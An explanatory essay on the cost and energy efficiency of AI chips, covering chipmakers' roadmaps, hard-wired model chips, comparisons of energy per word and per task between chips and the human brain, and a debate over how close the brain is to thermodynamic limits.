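Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, adjusted for inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles about every 1.7 years, faster than the two and a half years that Alexander suggested. To measure performance, Epoch multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in its number format. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gains nothing on this measure, so new formats inflate it less than they inflate Nvidia's figure.

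The 49% is an average over a very uneven period. Performance per dollar grew by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation after the H100. With only twelve quarters of data and one big change of generation, the trend could easily look different in a few years. Profit margins also affect the trend. Epoch prices Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e appears about two and a half times as cost-effective as the average chip sold in late 2025. Competition could therefore lower the price of computation for a while by reducing margins, even if chips did not improve.

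Energy efficiency has improved a little more slowly, at roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gave about the same rate of improvement in 2026. The computation used to train leading language models has grown much faster, increasing fivefold a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Developers have made up the difference by using more chips and more electricity.

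### What manufacturers have promised

Manufacturers can still improve the transistor itself. The newest design replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets and wraps the gate all the way around each one. This gives the gate more control over the current, which reduces leakage and allows shorter transistors. Samsung began making these transistors in 2022, and Intel and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, followed in 2025. After that, manufacturers hope to stack the transistors. Standard logic gates need two complementary types, which now sit side by side, and placing one on top of the other would save area without making either smaller. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the large chipmakers, has put these stacked pairs on its roadmaps for the early 2030s.

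Chipmakers are also moving the wires that deliver power to the back of the chip. Until recently, these wires shared the space above the transistors with the wires that carry signals. Moving them makes room for signals and shortens the path that the current takes, so less voltage is lost. Intel introduced this in its 18A process in 2025. TSMC planned it for its A16 process, which has slipped to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

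Transistors are shrinking less than chip generation names such as A16 suggest. The 16 stands for 16 ångströms, or 1.6 nanometres, but no part of the transistor is that small. In the "3 nm" generation, neighbouring gates are 48 nanometres apart. Ho and colleagues report that in the 2022 edition of the IEEE's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, industry experts forecast that this distance would fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037.

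The promised gains are correspondingly modest. TSMC (2026) announced that circuits made with its A13 process, due in 2029, will take up 6% less area than with A14, due a year earlier. Another refinement, N2U, will cut power by 8–10% or raise speed by 3–4%. Full generations bring larger gains. When TSMC announced A14 in 2025, it promised up to 30% less power than its 2 nm process at the same speed, and over 20% more logic in the same area. The energy saving is about the same as in the fixed-voltage example, but the gain in density is much smaller. Three years separate the two processes, so this is about 13% more operations per joule each year, and designers would have to find the rest of the 40% elsewhere.

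Printing finer patterns would help increase density. Chipmakers print their smallest features with extreme ultraviolet light. A new type of machine, called High-NA, focuses that light through a wider opening and can print lines about 40% narrower. Intel planned to use it for 14A, the successor to 18A, but TSMC does not intend to use it for any process through 2029. Wccftech's *TSMC Maps Out A13 “1.3nm” & A12 “1.2nm” Nodes For 2029* (2026) attributes TSMC's decision to cost.

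TSMC's plans for packaging are more ambitious. A chip-printing machine can expose only about 8.5 square centimetres at once (an area called a reticle), and the H100 nearly fills it. To build anything larger, TSMC mounts several chips side by side on a shared base, together with stacks of memory. Its largest package now covers 5.5 reticles. TSMC expects to produce a 14-reticle package in 2028, with about ten large processors and 20 stacks of memory, and in 2029 a 40-reticle system that takes up most of a wafer. Signals travel shorter distances within a package than between packages, which saves energy. TSMC also plans to put optical links inside the package, and claims that they use half as much power as plug-in ones.

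Packaging already affects how many AI chips are made and what they can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and stacked memory, rather than the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks in production in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold on a new index that counts memory and communication as well as arithmetic.

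### Memory, wires, heat and factories

Manufacturers stack memory beside the processor partly because the memory on the processor has almost stopped shrinking. This fast memory, called SRAM, uses six transistors for each bit, and *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) notes that its area has not decreased much in recent processes. TSMC's SRAM cell was the same size, 0.021 square micrometres, in its 5 nm process and in the main version of its 3 nm process. The 2 nm process fits somewhat more SRAM into the same area. An H100 has 50 megabytes of SRAM in its main shared store and 80 gigabytes of slower memory beside the chip, so nearly all the weights of a large model have to come from outside. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 640 picojoules from external memory, compared with 5 from a small SRAM next to the arithmetic circuits.

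Wires have also gained little from shrinking. A centimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, and Ho and colleagues found that this figure hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. A signal that travels a millimetre at 0.7 volts therefore loses about 0.05 picojoules, however small the transistors at either end. Narrower wires don't help much, because their resistance rises faster than their capacitance falls, which delays the signal. Better insulation between the wires could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most, since glass has four times the dielectric constant of empty space. Many materials with a lower dielectric constant than glass are too brittle to survive manufacturing.

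Stacking processors on top of one another would shorten the wires but make cooling harder. An H100 package gives off up to 700 watts, and its processor covers 814 square millimetres. That is about 0.9 watts per square millimetre, though the processor's own figure is slightly lower because the package's memory uses some of the power. A stack of ten such processors would push about ten times as much heat through the same surface, and heat from the lower layers would also have to pass through those above. Memory is easier to stack because it uses much less power.

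Designers can reduce the heat by running each layer slowly at a low voltage. Nvidia's test chip worked at voltages from 1.05 down to 0.46, with clock rates from 1,760 megahertz down to 152. By the formula for switching energy, each operation at the lowest setting uses about a fifth as much energy as at the highest. Since the chip also runs at about a twelfth of the speed, it gives off about a sixtieth of the heat. If we ignore leakage, sixty slow layers would produce as much heat as one fast layer and do five times as much computing, but they would require paying for sixty layers of silicon.

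Factory costs are another obstacle to shrinking chips. A leading-edge factory costs $20 billion or more, and a single High-NA lithography machine costs nearly $400 million. More than 20 companies made the most advanced logic chips in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel try to today. Moore's law was originally about the cheapest way to make a component, so it could end for financial reasons while smaller transistors are still physically possible.

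### How far conventional chips are from their limit

Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated the most operations per joule that conventional chips could ever achieve. For 4-bit operations, they added up the energy needed to switch the transistors and to charge the wires between them.

The estimate for transistors starts from the least heat that erasing one bit must release (the Landauer limit) and multiplies it by ten to a few hundred, because a switch that used only this minimum would be unreliable. A simple 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in a given operation. Real chips have additional circuitry, estimated from the H100 to be about ten times the minimum. The estimate therefore allows for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

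For the wires, they multiplied capacitance per unit length, average length, number of wires and voltage squared. The usual factor of one half drops out because a wire both charges and discharges. They let the voltage range from 0.1 to 0.6 volts and the average wire length from 12.5 to 190 nanometres. They left out leakage because they calculated that it would usually be negligible. They then drew many random combinations of values from these ranges and looked at the spread of results.

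The central estimate of the limit was 4.7 x 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Dividing by 16 allows a comparison with the H100, since 16-bit numbers are four times as long and the work of multiplying grows with the square of the length. On this estimate, conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of about five either way, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. At 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years, bringing chips to the limit in the late 2030s, though progress would probably slow before then.

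The 200-fold figure depends on improvements beyond those in the industry's own roadmap. The roadmap's projections for 2037 are a supply of 0.6 volts, gates 38 nanometres apart and no change in the capacitance of wires. With those values and 300 wires per operation (the middle of the paper's range), the paper's formula gives a gain over the H100 of only about 11-fold. Most of the remaining gain would require much lower voltages and much smaller transistors, which may be physically possible, but nobody has a firm plan to mass-produce such chips.

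The estimate may also be too low or too high. Ho and colleagues considered only digital chips that keep memory apart from logic and lose their switching energy as heat. They excluded in-memory computing, analog circuits, optical connections and reversible computing, any of which might do better. But they counted only the short wires within the arithmetic circuits and left out the energy used to fetch numbers from external memory, which is large in present systems.

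Energy is now a small part of the cost of computation. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 chip, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023, would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If hardware became ten times cheaper without becoming more efficient, the electricity would cost as much as the chip. A limit on energy efficiency would then also limit how cheap computation could get.

### Chips with the model in the wiring

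A more drastic way to save energy is to build a chip that can run only one AI model. Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, fixes a model's weights in the chip's circuitry, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. Its first chip, HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder Bajic reports that HC1 produces 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for a single user. Bajic says this is nearly ten times faster than the best alternative, and that the chip uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build.

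Finer manufacturing can't explain the gain. According to Taalas' *Products*, TSMC makes HC1 with a 6 nm process, which is older than the H100's, and the chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres. This works out to between six and seven transistors per weight, including those used for arithmetic, while SRAM needs six to store a single bit.

These are the company's own measurements, and measuring speed per user favors its chip. A GPU normally serves many users at once and applies each weight it fetches to all their requests, so its total output is much higher than the output any one user sees. Tokens per joule at full load would be a fairer comparison. Bajic also admits that HC1 answers somewhat less well than the same model on a GPU, because it compresses the weights to 3 and 6 bits. The next generation will use a standard 4-bit format.

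The main disadvantage is that a new model needs a new chip, although users can vary how much text the existing model considers and make small adjustments to its behaviour. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change between models, and that Taalas needs about two months to prepare a new design. Large models are also a problem, because the second chip, HC2, is meant for about 20 billion weights, and a model with a trillion would need about 50 of them.

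Fixed wiring therefore suits a model that many people will use for a long time, but AI developers have tended to replace their best models within months. Smaller models for routine tasks may stay in use longer. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and plans to combine Taalas's technology with GPUs (AMD, 2026).

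## Does the brain still beat chips on energy, memory and learning?

An H100 chip can draw 700 watts, while the brain runs on about 20. People often argue for brain-like hardware on the grounds that chips need all the improvement they can get just to catch up with biology. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the vast infrastructure that AI can need to reproduce a small fraction of the brain's abilities. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) compares the same 20 watts with the megawatts that the largest AI models consume during training.

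These comparisons mix up different things. Developers train a model once, so training corresponds to a person's education rather than to an afternoon's thinking. Watts measure how fast a system uses energy, not how much work it does. If an H100 answers 64 people at once, each person accounts for about 11 watts. A fair comparison divides energy by some unit of work, and much of the disagreement about brains and chips comes from the choice of unit.

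### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp first compares energy use per word, since people and language models both produce words. People usually converse at about 200 words a minute, or 3.3 a second, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Language models produce tokens, and Olin-Ammentorp counts two tokens as one word. On that basis, 12 models running on Nvidia's H100 or B200 chips used significantly less energy per word than a person does.

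Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose team built that benchmark, report a similar result from newer measurements in *Where Do the Joules Go?*. They ran each model at its most efficient setting on B200 chips, and chat replies averaged 717 tokens and 184 joules. That is about half a joule per word, or a twelfth of the brain's figure.

These measurements cover only the GPUs. Luo, Li and colleagues (*Where Does the Energy Go?*, 2026) metered a whole server and found that its GPUs used 55–59% of the energy. Bahi (*TokWatt*, 2026) cites a similar result from Google, whose AI service used 1.7 times as much energy as its active AI chips once idle machines and cooling were included. Multiplying half a joule by 1.7 gives about 0.9 joules, still well below 6.

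The size of the model and the conditions it runs in matter more. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives 0.36 to 7.2 joules per token, depending on model size, so the largest models could use 14 joules per word. Bahi, who collected 134 published estimates, puts a short answer from a mainstream chat service at 0.34 watt-hours, or about 1,200 joules. Such an answer has 250 to 500 tokens, which works out to 5 to 10 joules per word. In everyday service, chips and brains seem to use about the same energy per word.

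The brain's 6 joules per word also depend on what we count. Olin-Ammentorp includes the energy for keeping the body alive and processing sights and sounds, because the brain can't switch these functions off while a person talks. But *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025) notes that the brain's power stays close to 20 watts whether a person is resting or thinking. If talking raised that power by 5%, for example, the extra energy would be only 0.3 joules per word, less than the efficient chips use.

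Other ways of counting make the brain look less efficient. It needs a body much as a chip needs a data centre, and a body running on 100 watts uses 30 joules per word. If we count all the energy the brain uses in a day, but the person talks for only two hours, each word takes 72 joules. These estimates range from 0.3 to 72 joules per word, so they don't show that either side is clearly ahead, but they do rule out the enormous gap that the comparison with training suggests.

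A word is also a poor unit of thought. People can plan a route or recognise a face without using words, and the same sentence may take a second or a year of thought. Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges this problem and adds a second comparison based on synapses.

### Why chips need many users at once

The low figures for chips depend on batching, the practice of applying each weight that a chip fetches to many users' requests at once. With 64 users, one reading of the weights yields 64 tokens. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as:

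E = (mb + k)/b

When a language model serves a batch of b requests together, each token takes k/b + m joules, where k is the energy each step takes regardless of batch size (mostly to fetch the model's weights) and m is the extra energy for each user. If k is 32 joules and m is 0.5 joules, a token takes 32.5 joules with one user and 1 joule with 64. Doubling the batch to 128 saves only another 0.25 joules per token, because the energy can never fall below m.

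These values are invented, but real ones can be similar. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran models one request at a time on a server with eight H100s and measured 9.8 to 33 joules per token, on average 6.6 times as much as under a full load. The server produced about an eleventh as many tokens per second but drew only a third less power. At two tokens per word, each word for a lone user took 20 to 66 joules of GPU energy, three to eleven times the brain's 6 joules.

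Larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token, and the chip has to store intermediate results for every conversation, which take up more memory as the text grows. Running the Qwen 3 32B model on a B200, Chung and colleagues could process 512 chats at once but only 128 long reasoning problems, which used 0.31 joules per token compared with 0.15 for the chats.

Each user's prompt requires its own processing, so it adds to m, and batching does little to reduce that work. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) tested this with replies of only ten tokens. Batching 16 requests cut the energy per token 6.3-fold when each prompt was 512 tokens long, but only 1.17-fold when each was about 4,000.

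The brain's clearest energy advantage is probably that it can process a single stream of events efficiently, without batching. A data centre can batch requests from thousands of users, but a robot that has to catch a falling cup can't wait for 63 other requests to fill a batch. It could send its camera images to a data centre, but that takes time and needs a reliable connection. Taalas's hard-wired chips address this dependence on batching in a different way, by removing most of k.

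### Energy per synaptic event

The arrival of a spike at a synapse is the brain's nearest equivalent to one multiplication and addition in an artificial network. Olin-Ammentorp assumes an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which gives 7 x 10^13 to 7 x 10^14 such events per second. Since the brain uses about 20 watts, that is 3.5 to 35 trillion events per joule.

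Most of the 170 AI chips and systems in the survey that Olin-Ammentorp uses perform fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers reach or exceed that. Newer chips do better. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 9 x 10^15 4-bit operations per second and 1,000 watts, or 9 trillion operations per joule. However, manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while the estimate for the brain counts a synaptic event as one. Counted the same way, the B200 performs about 4.5 trillion operations per joule, just above the bottom of the brain's range. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips will reach the top of the range about six years after the B200, in the early 2030s. These are peak figures, though, and a chip waiting for data from memory falls far short of its peak.

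*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives the brain a much higher figure of 5 x 10^13 to 5 x 10^15 operations per joule, or roughly 30 to 3,000 times as many as current AI hardware. Both estimates assume the brain uses 20 watts, so they differ only in their figures for how much computing it does. The higher one implies 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second, which is 14 to 140 times the number of synaptic events. It could be right if each event is worth dozens of digital operations, but the paper warns that its units aren't strictly comparable.

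Synapses do more than multiply. Their strength changes over seconds as well as years and responds to chemical signals such as calcium and norepinephrine. Dendrites, the branches of the receiving neuron, also combine inputs in ways that a simple sum doesn't capture. If a chip needed 100 operations to reproduce one synaptic event, the brain would be doing the equivalent of 350 to 3,500 trillion operations per joule, far more than any current chip.

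But some of this complexity may only compensate for unreliable parts. Chance affects how much neurotransmitter a spike releases, so the brain may use many synapses to do what one reliable connection could. Artificial networks handle language well with simple weights, which suggests that language doesn't require most of this complexity. It is harder to say whether other abilities require it.

### Energy per completed task

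Energy per completed task is arguably the fairest measure, because most people want finished work from an AI rather than words or multiplications. It can differ greatly from energy per token, since a model that reasons before it answers may write thousands of tokens that the user never reads. Chung and colleagues found that answers to reasoning problems took 4,625 joules on average, 25 times as much as chat replies, because they contained ten times as many tokens and each token took more energy. AI agents, which call a model repeatedly and run other programs in between, also have to process a growing record of what they have done.

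Failed attempts add to the energy an agent uses to complete a task. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) describes an agent that failed at a logic problem twice before solving it, which took 487 joules and 21 calls to the model. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for failures by dividing the energy of all attempts by the number of successes. If successes and failures take the same energy, an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time uses four times the energy of a single attempt for each task it completes.

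Abkin and colleagues tested agents running on 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the same models on 29 coding and data tasks. The 4-bit versions used 6–16% less energy per token on average. But on some tasks they sent so many badly formed requests, repeated so many tests or gave so many wrong answers that they used more energy per completed task, up to 3.5 times as much. Using shorter numbers on chips can therefore save less energy per completed task than per token.

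The table converts several 2026 figures into the time that a 20-watt brain could run on the same energy.

| Task | Energy (kJ) | Running time of a brain | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply (Chung and colleagues) | 0.18 | 9 seconds | GPUs, large batches |
| Short chat answer (Bahi) | 1.2 | 1 minute | Estimate for a full service |
| Reasoning answer (Chung and colleagues) | 4.6 | 4 minutes | GPUs, large batches |
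| Coding or data task, one attempt (Abkin and colleagues) | 2–7 | 2–6 minutes | GPU and processors, no batching |
| Competition maths problem (Luo and colleagues) | 313 | 4.4 hours | Whole server, no batching |
| Task given to a coding agent (Bahi) | 540 | 7.5 hours | Rough estimate from usage logs |
| Repair of a software fault (Luo and colleagues) | 2,989 | 42 hours | Whole server, no batching |

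Bahi's figure for coding agents is the least reliable in the table. It comes from one analyst's usage logs and assumed values for energy per token, and no provider has disclosed how much energy reprocessing earlier text takes.

The maths problems come from the AIME, an American school competition that allows three hours for 15 problems. A brain uses 60 watt-hours in that time, so a contestant who solved 12 problems, which few do, would use 5 watt-hours per correct answer. Yang and Armour found that models scoring at least 80% on recent AIME problems used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours of GPU energy per correct answer under a full load. If we multiply these figures by 1.7 to account for overheads, the most efficient model used about half as much energy per correct answer as this contestant, and the least efficient used 17 times as much.

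Those models had similar scores, but their energy use varied 33-fold. Running the same models on four kinds of GPU system changed their energy use less, by a factor of about four. Choosing a different model might therefore save more energy than buying a different chip.

Agents look worse when they repair software. Luo and colleagues tested one on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in published programs. The server drew an average of 1,406 watts and took about 35 minutes per task. OpenAI's reviewers judged that an experienced engineer could fix most faults in the set within an hour. A brain uses 72 kilojoules in that time, about a fortieth of what the server used per task. Including the engineer's whole body and a 100-watt computer raises the total to 720 kilojoules, still only about a quarter of the server's energy. However, the server ran just one task at a time and used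 63 times as much energy per token as when it served many chat users, so a busy data centre could probably narrow the gap a good deal.

It isn't clear how fast energy per task is falling. According to Bahi, Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. But Yang and Armour found no clear trend in energy per benchmark point among 86 open models released between 2024 and 2026. Newer models scored higher, although those that reason before answering also used more energy on some hardware.

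### Memory

Olin-Ammentorp finds a much larger gap in memory. Larger synapses are generally stronger, and neuroscientists can distinguish about 26 sizes, or about 4.7 bits per synapse. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which gives 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest system in the survey of 170 holds 288 gigabytes, so by this estimate a brain holds 200 to 2,000 times as much.

Comparing the brain with a single chip understates how much memory computers can use, because large models run on many chips at once. Nvidia sells a rack of 72 GPUs with about 20 terabytes of fast memory, and three such racks would match the lower estimate for the brain. However, each rack draws over 100 kilowatts. Two large hard disks can hold 59 terabytes and use no more power than a brain, but reading them in full takes more than a day. By contrast, a synapse applies its stored strength as soon as a spike arrives.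 Engineers can't yet match both the brain's capacity and its power use in memory fast enough to compute with.

Yang and Armour ran two models that were too large for the fast memory of a GH200, which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. They kept 57% of one model's weights and 91% of the other's in the processor's slower memory. Each token then took 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy as they would have expected from models that fit in fast memory.

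Estimates of the brain's memory capacity are very uncertain. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) notes that they vary widely, and that other possible storage sites, such as dendrites, support cells called astrocytes, and even DNA or RNA, could hold much more than synapses do.

Capacity may also be a poor measure of how much someone knows. A language model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up half a terabyte, less than 1% of the lower estimate for the brain, yet it can recall more facts than any person. The brain presumably needs much of its capacity for things a language model doesn't need to do, such as controlling a body and remembering one person's life.

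### Learning

A human body running on 100 watts uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp finds that training a language model with 10 billion weights takes about the same energy. Such a model is small by current standards. The comparison counts the whole body because people learn partly by moving around and gathering information.

The energy used in training depends as much on the amount of text as on the number of weights. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. A model with 10 billion weights therefore needs 1.2 x 10^22 operations. H100s working at 40% of their peak efficiency would use about 6 megawatt-hours to perform them.

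In practice, developers train small models on much more text to make them perform better. Meta reported using 1.46 million hours of H100 time to train Llama 3.1 8B. At 700 watts per chip, that is about 1,000 megawatt-hours, or as much energy as 47 human bodies use in 25 years. Training the largest model in the same family, with 405 billion weights, used as much energy as nearly 1,000 human bodies use in that time.

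Meta trained these models on about 15 trillion tokens. A person who listened to speech for 16 hours a day would hear about 1.8 billion words in 25 years, several thousand times less language. People also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and they are born with brains whose structure evolution has shaped, so the word count understates the information available to them. Even so, people seem to need far less language than current models do.

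On the other hand, a trained model can serve many people, while every child has to learn from the beginning. If a million people used the largest Llama model, each one's share of the training energy would be about 22 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a human body uses in nine days.

The brain is also very good at adding to what it knows. Someone can learn a new colleague's name in a few seconds, while their whole body uses a few hundred joules, and the brain changes mainly in the regions involved in the experience. Training a language model usually adjusts all its weights, and Olin-Ammentorp finds that there is not yet an efficient and effective way to select which weights to update in a large model.

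As partial substitutes, developers can retrain a small set of added weights or put new information in the prompt, where the model can use it immediately. But the model doesn't retain the prompt between conversations, so the chip has to process or reload the text for each new one, which uses a little extra energy each time.

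## How close is the brain to the limits of physics?

Brains and chips use broadly similar amounts of energy per word, but that doesn't show how close either is to the physical limit of efficiency. Machines can become much more efficient than the brain only if evolution left it far from that limit; otherwise, engineers can at best match it. Estimates of the brain's distance from the limit range from a factor of about ten to millions, mainly because people define the limit differently.

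### The least heat that erasing a bit can release

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat when it erases information. A simple memory could be one particle in a box with a partition across the middle, storing 0 if the particle is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. To erase the bit, a device has to make the particle end up on the left whichever side it started on, so two possible starting states lead to one final state.

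The basic laws of motion never merge two histories like this. Anyone who knew the exact final state of everything could in principle work out how it started. The record of where the particle began must therefore end up somewhere else, and in an ordinary computer it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding molecules. This raises the entropy of the surroundings (roughly, the number of ways their molecules could be arranged) by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding that much entropy at absolute temperature T takes this much heat:

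E = kT ln 2

Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, is kT ln 2, or about 3 x 10^-21 joules at body temperature (310 kelvin). *Landauer's Principle* (2016) calls the result "somewhat disputed", but both sides of the argument about the brain accept it. Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested it in 2012 with a microscopic glass bead that a laser trap held in one of two positions. The average heat approached kT ln 2 when they took tens of seconds over each erasure, and was higher when they erased faster.

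Twenty watts is enough for about 7 x 10^21 of these minimal erasures per second. The brain has perhaps 7 x 10^13 synaptic events per second, so each event uses about 10^8 times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. If the brain has ten times as many synapses, the ratio is 10^7. Joe Carlsmith, who interviewed neuroscientists and physicists for a 2020 report on the brain's computation, used the same limit to cap how much the brain could compute. However its neurons work, a 20-watt brain that erases at least one bit per operation can't perform more than 7 x 10^21 operations per second.

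A ratio of 10^7 or 10^8 would measure waste only if each synaptic event erased just one bit. In late 2021 Yudkowsky put the brain's energy use at about half a million times the thermodynamic limit, and attributed this to the thousands of ions that neurons pump in and out of each stretch of fibre. His figure fits the calculation above if each synaptic event is equivalent to erasing 20 to 200 bits.

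### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

The best-known argument on the other side is Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on LessWrong, a web forum where many people discuss the future of AI. Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical energy limit for a computer of its size. He thinks this affects how far AI could improve after it matches the brain and what kind of hardware will run it. If brains are what efficient intelligence looks like, efficient machines should come to work like them, with memory and computing in the same place.

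Cannell accepts kT ln 2 as a bare minimum but argues that a real computer must use much more energy, because its switches must be reliable, a synapse does the work of many switches, and signals have to travel along wires. In 2023, a writer using the name DaemonicSigil replied to each of these points in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

### Does a reliable switch have to waste more?

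A bit must survive the jostling of the atoms around it. If an energy barrier of height E protects the bit, the chance that noise carries it over the barrier is roughly e^(-E/kT). Physicists usually state such small energies in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing a potential difference of one volt, or 1.6 x 10^-19 joules. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts fails about once in 50 tries, and a barrier of one electronvolt fails about once in 6 x 10^16 tries.

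Ordinary circuits dissipate all of a signal's energy when they change it, so Cannell takes one electronvolt, more than 50 times the Landauer limit, as the energy a reliable switch needs. He estimates that a GPU built from such switches would make about two errors a month. But that requires a failure rate near 10^-25, for which the formula gives a barrier of about 1.5 electronvolts. At one electronvolt, the same GPU would make about 80 errors a second. Raising the figure to 1.5 slightly strengthens his case.

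DaemonicSigil objected that a computer can erase a bit without losing all the energy that protects it. A longer post, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, describes a way to do this. The device first lowers the barrier between the 0 and 1 states so that a particle can hop between them. It then slowly raises the energy of the 1 state, so the particle tends to move to the 0 state, and finally puts the barrier back.

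Lifting a state takes work only if the particle is in it. When the 1 state stands at height h, a particle that hops freely is there with probability 1/(1 + e^(h/kT)). The average work of raising the state from zero to a great height is therefore

W = ∫ dh / (1 + e^(h/kT)) = kT ln 2

At the start, the particle is in the 1 state half the time. When that state's energy reaches 3kT, the particle is there less than 5% of the time, and at 40kT the chance is about 4 in 10^18. Raising the energy from 3kT to 40kT makes the erasure extremely reliable but adds only about 0.05kT to the average work, because by then the particle has almost certainly left the 1 state.

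Cannell replied that an average over many erasures does not show that any single erasure is reliable. But the calculation averages energy, and each erasure is almost certain to succeed. Cannell also argued that something has to move the barrier, and that this machinery needs reliable parts that also use energy. DaemonicSigil responded that the barrier moves the same way every cycle, whatever the bit was, so moving it creates no new information to erase. Landauer's own analysis depends on the same assumption.

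Michael Frank, a leading researcher on low-energy computing whom both sides had cited, eventually joined the discussion and explained that his figure of about one electronvolt applied to conventional designs that discard the signal energy. More complicated procedures can in theory come closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take longer, and the equipment that controls them may also use substantial energy. Cannell's figure is a sound estimate for chips as engineers build them now, but it isn't a thermodynamic limit.

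### How much work does a synapse do?

Cannell treats each synaptic event as an analog multiplication, in which the synapse scales an incoming signal by its stored strength. An analog signal in a neuron consists of many charged particles, and their number varies randomly. With N particles, the variation is about √N, so the signal can convey roughly √N distinct levels. Distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) therefore takes about 256², or 65,536, particles. Each particle requires about 0.1 electronvolts, so one multiplication uses at least 6,000 electronvolts.

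The table lists this alongside the other energies in the dispute. Its figure for a conventional chip is adapted from the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, and excludes the energy for fetching numbers from memory.

| Event | Energy (electronvolts) |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.02 |
| 8-bit digital multiplication that pays only for erasing its inputs | 0.3 |
| One reliable switch that discards its signal energy | 1 |
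| 8-bit multiplication on a conventional chip at its estimated limit | 5,000 |
| 8-bit analog multiplication, by Cannell's estimate | 6,000 |
| One synaptic event, with the brain's 20 watts shared equally | 180,000–1,800,000 |

Even if we accept his figure, the brain uses 30 to 300 times his minimum energy for synapses. He attributes most of the difference to the energy used by wiring.

The 8-bit assumption matters a lot because each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of particles needed. Measurements of synapse size suggest an average of about 5 bits, which would need only about 1,000 particles and 100 electronvolts. Cannell answers that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, even if they can run on fewer afterwards, and that the most precise synapses account for most of the total. If one synapse in ten needed 8 bits and the rest needed 5, the average minimum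 would be about a ninth of his figure.

DaemonicSigil rejected the analog assumption because nothing in physics forces a computer to multiply with analog signals. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs to erase only its 16 input bits, which takes about 0.3 electronvolts in total. Cannell called this nonsense because it leaves out the many switches and wires inside a digital multiplier. His objection is fair for any multiplier that engineers know how to mass-produce. But a circuit that doesn't erase its intermediate results can in principle avoid dissipating energy on them, so 0.3 electronvolts is the better answer to a question about thermodynamics.

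Yudkowsky made a cruder objection in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023). A synapse releases around 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules per spike, and thousands of ions then flow through the receiving cell's membrane. The cell has to pump all of them back. He could not see how so much irreversible pumping could be close to the most efficient way to pass on one signal.

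Cannell replied that a synapse also stores and adjusts its strength, and that doing all this electronically would take 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. He also pointed out that the number of ions crossing the membrane matches what his precision formula predicts. That match would be impressive if we knew the brain needed the precision, but as Yudkowsky answered, Cannell's reply doesn't show why the job requires thousands of particles.

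Another reader in the same discussion compared the brain to a gas. Simulating every particle of a gas might take 10^15 operations per second, but nobody would say that the gas itself performs that many. A comment on the prize's award post applies the point to Carlsmith's report, which estimates how much computing would be enough to model the brain's mechanisms and reproduce what it can do, rather than how much computing the brain performs. A synapse may be nearly optimal for exactly what it does, even if much less would be enough for thought.

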